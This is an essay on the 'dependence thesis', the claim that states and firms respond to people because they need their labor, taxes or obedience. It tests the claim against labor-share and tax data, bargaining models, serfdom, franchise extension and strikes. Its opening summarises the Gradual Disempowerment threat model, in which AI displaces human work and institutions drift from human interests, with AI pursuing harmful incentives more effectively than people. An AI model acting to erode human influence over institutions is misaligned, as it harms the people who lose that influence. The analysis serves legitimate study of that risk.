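# Do institutions answer to people because they need their work?

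## The claim that institutions serve people because they need them

The dependence thesis is the claim that institutions respond to ordinary people mainly because they depend on them. An institution here is a lasting organization with power over people's lives, chiefly a state or a firm. It may depend on people for work, taxes, military service or obedience. Historians and political scientists have long used versions of the idea to explain why rulers who needed money and soldiers granted parliaments, schools and votes. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up because it implies that institutions lose this reason to respond to people if machines can do the work.

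The best-known recent version comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a loss of human influence that needs no machine uprising and no conspiracy. Companies, governments and individuals each hand tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, and people's hold over those organizations weakens as a by-product. The argument has six steps:

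1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them doing so: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labor and thought.
3. If that reliance shrinks, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
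5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies turn wealth into political influence.
6. If several systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, possibly to the point where they cannot secure their own survival.

Much of this argument is a forecast about AI, but history and social science can already examine its claim that institutions have served people because they relied on them. Kulveit and colleagues make this claim with varying strength. In their summary, they write that institutions have stayed in line with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". When discussing states, they write that the pressure from dependence "may be even more significant" than elections. One solid counterexample would refute the "only" version, but even a great many might not refute the "may be" version. For automation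 to be as dangerous as they think, the argument needs roughly a claim between these two, that institutions have served people mainly because they needed them.

### Explicit control and implicit pressure

The argument depends mostly on the second step's distinction between explicit control and implicit pressure. People exert explicit control when they deliberately try to steer an institution, for example by voting, boycotting a company, or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. Implicit pressure requires no such intent. A government that wants a productive economy pays for schools, whether or not parents campaign for them. A ruler has to consider which orders police officers will obey if their relatives are in the crowd. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone pays them to work. Kulveit and colleagues remark that this pressure is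 hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

The distinction between explicit control and unintended pressure is less clear than it looks. Strikes are classed as explicit control, and they are certainly deliberate, but they work only because the employer needs the strikers. Buying things appears on both sides, as conscious choice and as unreflective habit. For the dependence thesis, it matters only whether the pressure would survive people becoming unnecessary, not whether they mean to exert it. The pressure from a strike would not survive, by definition. The pressure from voting might, since a ballot from someone with no job counts the same as any other. The most contestable part of the six steps is therefore the suggestion that votes also lose force once institutions stop needing the voters.

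### Older forms of the argument

David Hume made a related point in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would require people to give such creatures "gentle usage", but that people would not owe them justice and the creatures could hold no rights or property against their masters.

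Hume's creatures are helpless but may still be very useful to their masters, since he pictures them obeying commands and giving up whatever their masters want. They have no way to impose consequences for mistreatment, so the remark fits a theory of power better than a theory of need. It also suggests that if people lost all power over institutions, they might be left with only the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

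By 2021, one version of the worry about automation focused on democracy, drawing on the work of economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their account, elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters' demands and much to fear from refusing them. Industrialization strengthened both conditions. Elites had less to fear from voters because factories are harder to divide up than estates and their owners benefit from tax-funded schooling, while city crowds and mass armies made refusal more dangerous. Full automation could reverse these effects. Strikes and draft resistance would no longer give people leverage, machines could put down protests, and a large population living on welfare payments might demand far more redistribution than elites would tolerate. The argument also relies on the fact that states have existed for about five thousand years, but widespread democracy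 for only about two hundred. That fact alone proves little, because industrial economies are just as recent. The theory is also hard to confirm and gives culture almost no role. It requires an elite that weighs its options, whereas the argument of Kulveit and colleagues requires only many separate decisions to automate.

### Five terms and a bus company

Arguments about dependence often mix up several ideas, which a simple example can separate. Suppose a city's nurseries start opening half an hour later, and drivers with small children at the city bus company ask for later first shifts. If the company changes the roster, it is being responsive. Responsiveness is the degree to which an institution changes what it does when the people affected want or need something different.

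Accountability requires more than responsiveness, because people must be able to make an institution explain itself and penalize it when it fails them. The drivers have it if they can make the company explain a refusal and then take it to a tribunal, or vote out the council that owns it. A kind manager can respond to their requests without being accountable to them, but they could then lose the good roster when that manager leaves.

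The company depends on the drivers to the extent that it needs what they supply, measured by what it would lose without them. It would lose nearly everything, since without drivers no buses run and no fares come in. The drivers are indispensable if the company also has no adequate substitute, meaning it cannot replace what they supply at a bearable cost. If a thousand licensed applicants are waiting to be hired, the company still depends on having drivers, but it can do without these particular ones. A fleet of cheap driverless buses would remove its need for drivers altogether.

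Leverage is the power people gain from an institution's dependence on them when they can withhold what it needs. Even irreplaceable drivers may have very little leverage if the law bans strikes in public transport, if they cannot afford to miss a week's pay, or if they do not trust one another to stay on strike.

In the most familiar form of the dependence thesis, a bus company has to answer to its drivers because it needs them and cannot replace them, and they can stop work. The company's need can also protect drivers without any threat. Tired drivers crash buses, so a sensible company lets them sleep. This is implicit pressure in its purest form, but it protects drivers only so far as their welfare affects their driving. It gives the company no reason to care what happens to them after they retire.

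### How much institutions depend on work today

The labor share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work, is a usable starting point for judging how much institutions need people, though no single statistic measures that need. In the United States, workers in the nonfarm business sector received 52.8 percent of output as pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, a record low in a series that begins in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The labor share index in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) data fell by a further 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 percent.

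That measure excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households, and it includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own labor. A broader measure is the pay and benefits of all employees as a share of gross domestic income, which is everything that people and companies earn from production. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports from Commerce Department data that this share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter. If the current trend holds, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half.

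The labor share has not fallen in every rich country. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, the economists Autor and Kausik (2026) found that the American share fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019. Across eleven other countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, the average share rose by 0.06 percent a year between 1995 and 2021. Kulveit and colleagues described the American share as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century. They used a different measure, so the levels are not directly comparable, but the decline Autor and Kausik found makes "stable" hard to defend.

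A falling labor share does not show that employers need less work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked in American nonfarm business rose by 0.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, even as the labor share reached its low. The share measures what employers pay for work, which only partly indicates what they would lose without it. In a textbook competitive economy, where an hour's pay equals what the last hour adds to output, a labor share of 52.8 percent means that losing 1 percent of hours would reduce output by about half a percent. But if everyone stopped working, output would collapse whatever the labor share had been.

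Nor does a falling share have to make workers poorer. The average hourly wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour:

*wage = labor share × (output ÷ hours worked)*

If labor's share of output falls from 60 to 50 percent while output per hour doubles, the hourly wage rises by two thirds. Autor and Kausik estimate that the decline in the American labor share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their estimate assumes competitive markets, and they expect wages to fall along with the share where companies use market power to push it down. Even so, people can grow richer while institutions come to need them less, so rising pay is weak evidence that they are keeping their leverage.

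For states, tax is the more direct measure. The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, reports the share of tax revenue from each source in *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The figures below are for 2023, the latest year with final data for every member.

| | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Both together | Corporate income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.0% | 23.5% | 63.5% | 8.6% |
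| Germany | 26.4% | 38.4% | 64.8% | 6.0% |
| United Kingdom | 30.2% | 19.1% | 49.3% | 9.7% |
| OECD average | 23.7% | 25.5% | 49.2% | 11.9% |

The combined column only approximates taxes on work. It overstates them because personal income tax also falls on capital, self-employment, pensions and social transfers, which the OECD (2025) separates in a companion chapter. It also leaves out the sales and value-added taxes that workers pay out of their wages. Even so, the trend is fairly clear. In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social contributions rose from 11.3 percent of GDP in 1965 to 17.0 percent in 2023, by the OECD's figures, and preliminary data show both rising again in most member countries in 2024. States now rely more on taxing people's earnings, and this reliance grew even in the decades when the American labor share was falling.

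Governments depend on this revenue, but they may still be able to replace it. To replace all of it with corporate income tax, the average OECD government would have to collect about five times as much from companies as it does now. No government could do that quickly today. It seems more plausible in an economy where most income has already moved from wages to profits. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this case and compare it with states that depend on oil revenue.

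### Rival explanations, and what would test the claim

Institutions might also respond to people for reasons other than needing their work. Votes and law may force them to, because officials who ignore the public can lose elections or court cases, whatever the public contributes to the economy. Institutions may also fear revolt, which is possible whether or not people have jobs. Or they may respond out of moral obligation, which the French sociologist Émile Durkheim believed develops among people who do different work and rely on one another.

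These explanations are hard to separate from dependence because they tend to apply at the same time. Industrial workers in 1900 were needed, were numerous enough to be frightening, and were gaining the vote. Cases where only some of these conditions hold are more informative.

A group that institutions no longer need, but that keeps its rights and still gets results, would count against the thesis. Retired people are the obvious candidates. A defender can reply, with some justification, that they are protected by people who are still needed, such as their working children and everyone who expects to grow old. But if every unneeded group counts as protected, nothing short of full automation could count against the thesis, and a claim about the present should be testable now. A fairer test would compare unneeded groups that can vote with unneeded groups that cannot, or follow one group from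 before demand for its work collapses until long afterward, because rights can outlast the conditions that produced them by a generation or more. If such a group lost influence while its legal rights stayed the same, the thesis would gain a good deal of support.

In the opposite case, a group is badly needed but has no rights. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved people for almost everything they had, yet granted them no legal rights. Such cases show that being needed is not sufficient to secure rights, but the forecast about AI depends on its being necessary, which these cases do not disprove. A defender of the thesis would say that violence kept enslaved people from using the planters' need as leverage by withholding their work. That reply concedes that need alone can give an institution a reason to control people more tightly.

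## When being needed gives people power, and when it does not

Whether an institution's need for people gives them leverage or gives it a reason to control them depends largely on what each side could do without the other. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave this idea its best-known form. He objected to calling anyone powerful without saying over whom, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. In his theory, A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

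*power of A over B = dependence of B on A*

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can supply, and less the easier it is for B to get the same thing elsewhere, given the expense and difficulty of switching.

Emerson illustrated this with children. Two children who are each other's only playmates will probably take turns. If a third child moves in and befriends only one of them, the one with the new friend starts to get their way with the other. That child now has an alternative, though neither of the original pair has become stronger or more likable.

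The people an institution depends on usually depend on it too. A company may badly need its workers, but if each worker needs next month's wages even more, the company still has the advantage. An argument that people have power over an institution therefore has to consider how much they need it as well as how much it needs them.

Importance also differs from scarcity. Emerson asked whether people value physicists above plumbers because physics matters more or because physicists are harder to replace, and he thought replaceability was decisive.

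Emerson described four ways the weaker side can respond. It can learn to want less, find other suppliers, make the stronger side value the relationship more (often by giving that side status), or join with others so that the stronger side loses its alternatives, as workers do when they organize. But the stronger side can also look for other suppliers, as an employer does by buying a machine.

The theory's weakness is its breadth. Emerson thought dependence covered most or all of the kinds of power on a well-known list of the time, which included the power to punish. On that reading, a slave depends on a master to avoid being whipped. The theory can therefore describe both a plantation and a strike, but it cannot predict which of them a need for labor will produce.

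### A job worth 100

A small example quantifies the effect of alternatives. An owner has a job worth 100 and needs one worker to do it. Two workers are available, and nobody earns anything without a deal. One way to divide the 100 is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Suppose the parties arrive one at a time, and each collects what it adds to the amount those already present can produce. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it collects over every possible order of arrival.

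The owner and two workers can arrive in six orders. The owner adds 100 in the four orders where at least one worker has already arrived, so the owner's average is 66.7. Each worker adds 100 only in the one order where they arrive second, right after the owner, so each worker's average is 16.7.

If the workers unite and bargain as one, only two parties remain. Whichever arrives second adds the whole 100, so each side gets 50. This raises the workers' joint share from 33.3 to 50, the same as a single irreplaceable worker would get.

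Now suppose the owner can buy a machine that does the job at a cost of 10. The owner can then make 90 alone, so the united workers add only 10 when they arrive second and nothing when they arrive first. Their share falls to 5. In this example, united workers always get half of what the owner would lose without them, so they would get 30 if the machine cost 60. If the owner has already paid for the machine and it costs nothing to run, the workers get nothing.

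The Shapley value is a rule for dividing gains by contribution, and real bargains may turn out differently. For example, two separate workers might underbid each other until the wage was barely worth accepting. But the rule shows that the same work can earn very different amounts depending on who has an alternative.

The owner's need gives the workers leverage only if the owner lacks a cheap substitute and the workers stick together. Like the bus drivers, they must also be able to hold out. The even split assumes that neither side loses anything beyond the job if the deal fails. If the workers have no savings, going without pay might harm them as much as losing 40 would. They would then collect −40 when they arrive first and still collect 100 when they arrive second, so their average would drop to 30.

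Force can reduce the workers' share in the same way. If guards would do 40 worth of harm to workers who refused the job, the workers' share would fall to 30. The owner would gain 20, so hiring guards would be profitable at any price below 20. A fourth condition for leverage is therefore that the other side cannot cheaply force people to comply.

| Situation | Owner | Both workers together |
|---|---|---|
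| Workers bargain separately | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Workers unite | 50 | 50 |
| Workers unite, but a machine can do the job for 10 | 95 | 5 |
| Workers unite, no machine, and refusing costs them 40 | 70, before paying any guards | 30 |

### Scarce workers and the origins of serfdom

Plagues and conquests have repeatedly made farm workers scarce, which tests this fourth condition. The economist Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that scarcity was often the reason peasants lost their freedom. If he is right, being needed does not reliably win workers concessions.

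Domar reasoned that where land is free and anyone can start a farm, nobody will work for a landowner for less than they could earn on their own. Competition pushes wages up to nearly the value of what a worker produces, which leaves little for a landowner who does not farm. Landowners like this can live off their estates only if the government stops peasants from leaving. He concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers, and so had few great landlords.

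Russia was Domar's main case. From the middle of the fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars that it could not pay for out of taxes, so it gave its military servants land to live on. The land was worth little without peasants to farm it. After Russia began conquering the Volga region in 1552, peasants left the center for better soil, and landowners competed for those who remained. The military servants pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and had become serfs a century later. Domar noted that even in the early nineteenth century, Russian novelists conveyed a landowner's standing by the number of male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned the size of his land.

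The Russian state needed both soldiers and peasants, and it rewarded the soldiers at the peasants' expense. It was also hard for peasants to act together. Each village was collectively liable for its taxes, so those who stayed had to pay the share of those who left, and villages themselves objected to people leaving.

Domar thought the American South, with its vast fertile land and valuable crops, fitted his hypothesis almost too easily. Slavery there also shows that the benefit of workers being needed can go to their owners. Domar pointed out that in a well-organized slave market, a slave's price approaches the present value of everything that person will produce beyond the cost of their upkeep. When Eli Whitney's cotton gin made slavery more profitable, planters' greater need for labor enriched slave owners and gave them more reason to keep slaves.

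But the North had plenty of land too, and Domar could not fully explain why it used so few slaves. He admitted that free land was neither necessary nor sufficient for bondage, because the outcome depended on what governments chose to do, which his theory did not explain.

### The Black Death in western and eastern Europe

The Black Death, the plague that swept Europe between 1346 and 1353, is the hardest case for Domar's argument. It left far more land for each surviving peasant, so by his reasoning landlords everywhere had good reason to bind peasants to the land. Yet serfdom declined in western Europe, while landlords in much of the east tightened it over the following centuries, in what historians call the second serfdom.

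Domar conceded that his hypothesis was "of little value" for explaining England after the plague. He turned to politics for an explanation, suggesting that English landowners were divided. Masters, too, need to coordinate, and those who had lost most of their peasants would have welcomed free movement, at least for a while, because it let them attract other landowners' peasants.

In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) recount two other explanations. The historian Michael Postan held that serfs gained because they now had somewhere to go, such as vacant farms and workshops in towns. Robert Brenner replied in 1976 that scarcity could not explain either outcome, since the same shock had preceded both. He attributed the difference to class struggle.

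Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, showed how scarcity could push in both directions. In their model, an employer decides how much to spend on "guns", which stands for anything that makes refusal costly, including guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. A worker who turns down the job gets whatever life elsewhere offers, minus the harm that the employer can do first:

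*payoff from refusing = outside option − guns*

The employer then offers terms just good enough to be accepted, so a worker who takes the job ends up no better off than if they had turned it down.

In the model, employers use more force when they want more effort. They pay workers when production succeeds, which happens more often when people work hard, so an employer who wants hard work has to pay often. Force lets the employer pay less each time, which saves the most money when payments are frequent. Productive employers want more effort and so coerce more, which means a coerced worker is better off with an inefficient master. A slave trade therefore makes slaves worse off even if it enslaves nobody new, because the most productive masters outbid the others.

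When workers become scarce, output falls and its price rises, which makes each worker's effort more valuable and coercion more rewarding (Domar's effect). But scarcity also raises what workers could earn elsewhere (Postan's effect). Better alternatives give workers more to escape to, and also lead the employer to demand less effort and spend less on coercion. Scarcity increases coercion if it raises the value of what workers produce by more than it improves their alternatives.

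Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this as a plausible explanation for the split within Europe, though they do not test it. Western towns offered peasants a real alternative, while eastern towns were few and weak, and strong western demand for eastern grain kept the value of farm labor high.

Their conclusions also depend on their assumptions. If employers could dictate how hard people worked, neither prices nor outside options would affect the amount of coercion. If employers had to buy guns before knowing whether they would find workers, a shortage of workers would discourage coercion, because the guns might go unused. This last result fits earlier research by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who found that European colonizers more often set up coercive institutions in densely populated places.

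### Evidence from Estonia and Bohemia

Comparing countries cannot easily show whether being needed gives workers power, because the countries differed in their laws and politics as well as in their supply of workers. Two studies look within a single serf society instead.

In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) used Estonian records of the work serfs owed their lords. The plague of 1710–12 killed an estimated 57 percent of the population, but some manors lost everyone and others nobody. Within a county, the deaths were unrelated to any manor characteristic he could measure, so he could treat them as close to random. In 1732 the average manor demanded 27.5 days of labor a week for each haken, a local unit of about six hectares. A typical household held between a quarter and a half of a haken, so its members and hired hands together owed roughly seven to fourteen days of work a week.

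Lords demanded more labor from manors that had lost more people. Where the loss was one standard deviation greater, they demanded about 2 more days a week per haken, an increase of 8 percent. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of the disease, the estimated increase was about 5 days, or 20 percent. His figures for the plagues of the early 1600s and of 1657 imply increases of only 2 or 3 percent, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

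Estonian serfs had few places to go. Their German-speaking lords controlled access to the towns, helped one another return runaways, and could usually recognize serfs by their language. Raster found that labor scarcity increased coercion more where serfs had worse alternatives and lords had more power over the local labor market, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies. But none of the manors he studied were near towns open to serfs, so his study cannot show that such towns would have reversed the effect.

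Klein and colleagues studied 5,199 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, in 1757. Where households had little land, 10 percent more land went with nearly 4 percent more forced labor by people. When the measure included the work of draft animals, the increase was about 10 percent. Both effects faded as land per household rose. Serfs owed labor in return for land, so part of this pattern may simply be that those with bigger farms owed more. Raster's measure, days of work per unit of land, avoids that problem.

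Together, the two studies support Domar's argument fairly well for conditions where people cannot leave and the law favors their masters. In those conditions, the need for labor led masters to take more from people.

### What force could not get

Even then, masters could not get everything by force. Bohemian landlords used forced labor mainly for unskilled jobs that were easy to watch, and paid people to do work that required care. Klein and colleagues think forced labor with animals rose faster because an overseer could easily see whether a team had turned up. Serfs also shirked their duties, which made them costly to supervise.

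Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that coerced workers have reason to avoid learning skills useful only to their current master, because greater productivity would bring more coercion. A master who needs skill or care may therefore have to bargain for it. This protection depends on the work being hard to monitor, so cheaper surveillance would weaken it.

Coerced labor still exists on a large scale. Raster cites an International Labour Organization estimate that at least 27.6 million people were in forced labor in 2021, 2.7 million more than in 2016.

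Domar also described how bondage could end without anyone fighting it, with people gaining their freedom, in his words, "provided they stay poor". If population keeps growing and technology does not improve, wages fall toward subsistence. A free worker then costs little more than a slave and is less trouble, so there is no point in owning people.

The machine in the earlier example has a similar effect. Without it, the united workers could claim 50, and the owner would have paid up to 20 for guards to reduce that claim. Once a machine can do the job for 10, the workers' share is only 5, and guards could take no more than that from people who own nothing else. Being needed gave the workers bargaining power, but it also gave the owner a reason to use force against them. The machine removes most of that power and most of that reason. The owner might still want guards for other purposes, such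 as taking the workers' land or putting down a revolt.

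## Strikes, revolt and the winning of the vote

Between the 1830s and the 1920s, most western European countries gave the vote to working men they had excluded. This looks like the strongest case for the dependence thesis, because factories, mines and railways were coming to rely on those men at the same time. But industrial work could have helped them in two ways. It let them stop production by striking, and it crowded them into cities, where they could threaten revolt. Only the power to strike depends on someone needing the men's work, since a revolt can frighten even a government that has no use for the rebels.

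The English farm laborers who rioted in 1830 had little work to withhold because threshing machines were taking over their winter jobs. They smashed the machines instead. Aidt and Franck (2015) found that constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year, but it gave votes mainly to the middle class and left the laborers out.

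### Why a frightened elite might share power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why an elite that fears revolt might have to give people the vote as well as pay them to stay calm. People won't believe a promise to keep paying, because the elite has no reason to honor it once the danger has passed. The vote lets poor people set taxes themselves in later years, when they may no longer be a threat.

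For example, suppose a country has 80 poor people who earn 50 a year each and 20 rich people who earn 300 each. The highest workable tax is 30 percent, because at higher rates people would switch to producing at home, where the state cannot tax them. If the state taxes everyone at 30 percent and shares the money equally, each poor person has 65 and each rich person has 240. A revolution would permanently destroy 52 percent of the country's income and leave the rest to the poor, who would get 60 each.

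Revolt is possible only in some years, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump. An elite that keeps power pays up in those years and stops in the others. If *q* is the fraction of years in which revolt is possible, a poor person's average income under this arrangement is at most:

*50 + 15q*

People would get 60 from a revolution, so occasional payments can prevent one only if *q* is at least two thirds, or somewhat lower if people are impatient. If the danger is rarer, payments are not enough, but the vote is, because it gives people 65 every year. The rich would rather keep 240 than lose everything. They still have some reason to stall, since people who feel sure of getting the vote in the next crisis may accept a payment in this one.

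Acemoglu and Robinson reach the surprising result that a frequent threat of revolt makes the vote less likely. They think this may explain why workers in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state from Chancellor Otto von Bismarck but no real control over the government until 1919. All men over 25 could vote after 1870, but parliament could not appoint ministers. People may therefore win rights when their leverage comes and goes, because nobody expects it to last, but only benefits when it is constant.

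In this model, each person's output depends only on what that person owns, so the rich would lose nothing if the poor stopped working. The pressure on the rich comes entirely from the danger that the poor will seize their property. Industrial work might increase that danger by bringing people together in cities, but the theory would apply equally to a crowd of unemployed people.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote away again. In France, the revolution of 1848 brought universal male suffrage, but new restrictions disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850, and a coup followed in 1851. The assumption matters a great deal for the forecast about AI because, if people could neither strike nor revolt, the vote would have to survive without the pressure that first won it.

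British history fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced the reform bill in 1831 "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, the House of Commons saw no need for further reform. After an economic slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, it passed an act that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider whether elites extended the vote because they had come to believe in equality, or because parties were competing for new voters. They doubt the first explanation because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe decades before Sweden and Germany democratized. They doubt the second because the Conservatives who passed the 1867 act added far more voters in towns, where they were weak, and lost the next election. But they credit changing values for British women getting the vote,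 and they concede that the American evidence is more mixed. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski similarly finds, using data from the whole world, that governments extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, and to women for electoral reasons.

### Revolutions abroad and reform at home

The threat of revolution is hard to measure, because a government that takes it seriously may give way before anything happens. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutions in other countries as a proxy for the threat. News of a revolution abroad can encourage rebels at home and alarm their rulers, even if nothing has changed in the local economy. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark watched revolution spread across central Europe and promised reform to the crowd outside his palace.

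Aidt and Jensen identified 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main analysis on the 16 largest. In 12 western European countries, one additional event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and 75 percent higher odds of a major suffrage reform that year. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution, as one would expect if news and fear were responsible, and smaller but still positive in a broader sample of up to 21 countries.

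The main weakness is that revolutions came in waves, as in 1830, 1848 and 1917–19, so it is hard to separate fear of revolution from anything else that affected all of Europe in those years. When Aidt and Jensen controlled for whatever the countries had in common in a given year, the estimated effect shrank only slightly but became less certain. They also estimated that unmeasured causes could explain away the result only if they mattered at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones, which included income, schooling and war. On balance, this is fairly good evidence that fear of revolt helped people get the vote.

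But fear of revolution did not lead elites to extend the vote in every country. Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions abroad led to less reform in more unequal countries. They argue that this was because elites there had more to lose from democracy and so were more willing to use alternatives such as repression.

If elites gave people the vote to reduce conflict, this seems to have worked in at least one case. *Ballot or Bullet* (2022) compares British towns after the 1867 Reform Act and finds that conflict fell more where a larger share of people had gained the vote.

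### Workers who could stop production

The sociologist Adaner Usmani argues that poor people's leverage came from their ability to disrupt the routines that made elites rich, and that theories of revolt misunderstand this. He made the argument in a 2018 article, which he summarizes in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019). Rich people can each put pressure on a state by withholding investment. Workers have only their labor to withhold, so they must act together, which is easier in a large factory or mine than on scattered farms. Some workers have more leverage because they have scarce skills or work in industries that everyone else relies on.

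Usmani measured this capacity by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where organized labor has traditionally been strongest. Using data from dozens of countries over much of the modern period, he found that countries became more democratic as this share grew, other things being equal. The share was one of his two most consistent predictors of democracy.

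The other change was the decline of landlords, who often needed coercion to keep their workers. According to *Landowners and Democracy*, the hostility of labor-dependent landowners to democracy is reputedly the most robust finding in research on the subject. This fits the evidence from serf societies that masters can become more coercive when they need workers.

Usmani's measure counts jobs, and the same jobs that made strikes effective also brought large numbers of discontented people together, so it cannot show whether elites feared lost production or violent revolt. More direct evidence on strikes is weak. Aidt and Jensen report that an earlier study by Kim found a link between strikes and suffrage reform in 12 western European countries from 1880, but that the link does not hold up after controlling for lasting differences between the countries or for shocks they all shared.

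*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) summarizes a study of the major mass movements against governments between 1900 and 2006. The researchers recorded which group dominated each movement, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes or peasants. Democracy was most likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers. The evidence for middle-class movements was weaker, and movements led by peasants rarely brought democratic reform.

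Peasants grew these countries' food, so being needed was evidently not enough for them. Dahlum and colleagues suggest that peasants may have lacked either the power to change the regime or the desire for democracy. Industrial workers could coordinate through unions, labor networks abroad and social democratic parties. These help people organize demonstrations as much as strikes, so this study cannot separate the two routes either. Workers may also have been more willing to protest when a regime already looked weak. However, *Who Revolts?* (2019), the academic version of the study, accounts for plausible alternative explanations and still reports the same result for workers.

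### Coal, oil and choke points

Some workers can do far more damage than others by stopping work. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell built a history of democracy on this point in *Carbon democracy* (2009), an article he later expanded into a book. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries ran on coal. Large numbers of miners dug it, and railway workers and dockers moved it along a few main routes. A strike at the mines, railways or docks could shut down factories and leave homes cold. Mitchell thought that workers in earlier periods had plenty of demands and lacked only an effective way to make powerful people listen.

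Producing the same amount of energy took fewer workers with oil than with coal. Oil workers worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines and tankers replaced much of the labor of moving fuel, and a tanker could change course if dockers in one port went on strike. Morris (2017), in *McJihad*, recounts Mitchell's claim that strikes in 1911–12 influenced Winston Churchill's decision to switch the British navy from coal to oil, which in Emerson's terms was a search for another supplier.

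The navy also wanted faster ships that were easier to refuel, so the switch to oil alone is weak evidence of how much politicians feared miners. Oil also did not always make workers weak. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the shah, although the regime that followed was not a democracy. Britain kept universal suffrage after closing nearly all its coal mines, which suggests that the right to vote can outlast the leverage that helped win it.

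Mitchell's argument also implies that an economy can depend heavily on a small group. A largely automated economy might still need the technicians who keep its power stations running, but their leverage would help everyone else only if they chose to use it on others' behalf.

### Did democracy need skilled workers?

The political scientist Boix (2023) argues in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* that the kind of labor employers needed mattered more than the amount. Early factories split skilled crafts into simple tasks that almost anyone could learn. In American manufacturing, the proportion of skilled workers fell from 39 percent in 1850 to 23 percent in 1910. Factories depended on large numbers of workers but could easily replace each one. In Britain, labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845. Boix thinks full democracy was impossible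 under such inequality because the rich had too much to lose from majority rule.

Electric motors and assembly lines then created a demand for workers who could read instructions and maintain machines. The average annual wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 by 1924. As incomes became more equal, elites could accept democracy with less fear of redistribution. In this account, workers did not have to threaten anyone, because employers' need for skill mattered mainly by raising wages and narrowing the gap between rich and poor.

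The timing only partly fits the idea that people won the vote because industry needed their work. France and Switzerland gave all men the vote in 1848. By 1914, when the assembly line had barely begun to spread, about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections and universal male suffrage. The number of such states also fell from 28 after the First World War to 13 in 1940, even though industry still needed semiskilled workers.

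Researchers also disagree about how inequality affects democracy. Boix expects inequality to obstruct democracy, while in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory it can help bring about democracy by making revolt more attractive. Usmani found some evidence that more unequal countries were more likely to democratize, but Aidt and Jensen found that inequality weakened the response to revolutionary threats.

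Boix is less worried about automation than most writers who stress the need for workers. In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads* (2022), he finds little support for the idea that automation will automatically endanger democracy. Incomes are now ten to fifteen times higher than at the start of industrialization, which he thinks should soften the political effects, though he expects that politicians could become less accountable to voters. High average income is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't determine who would receive that income if wages disappeared.

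### Black South Africans and Palestinians

In *Liberation and Democratization* (2000), the sociologist Mona Younis examined the effect of economic dependence on the South African and Palestinian national movements, which had very different results. She argued that Black South Africans gained leverage because the economy included them as workers, while Palestinians' exclusion from the Israeli economy limited their leverage.

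South Africa's mines, farms and factories relied on Black labor throughout the apartheid era. For decades, this reliance mainly gave the government a reason to control where Black people could live and work. That began to change when workers organized. A wave of strikes hit Durban in 1973, the government legalized Black unions in 1979, and by the mid-1980s unions were among the government's most powerful opponents. South Africa held its first election open to people of all races in 1994.

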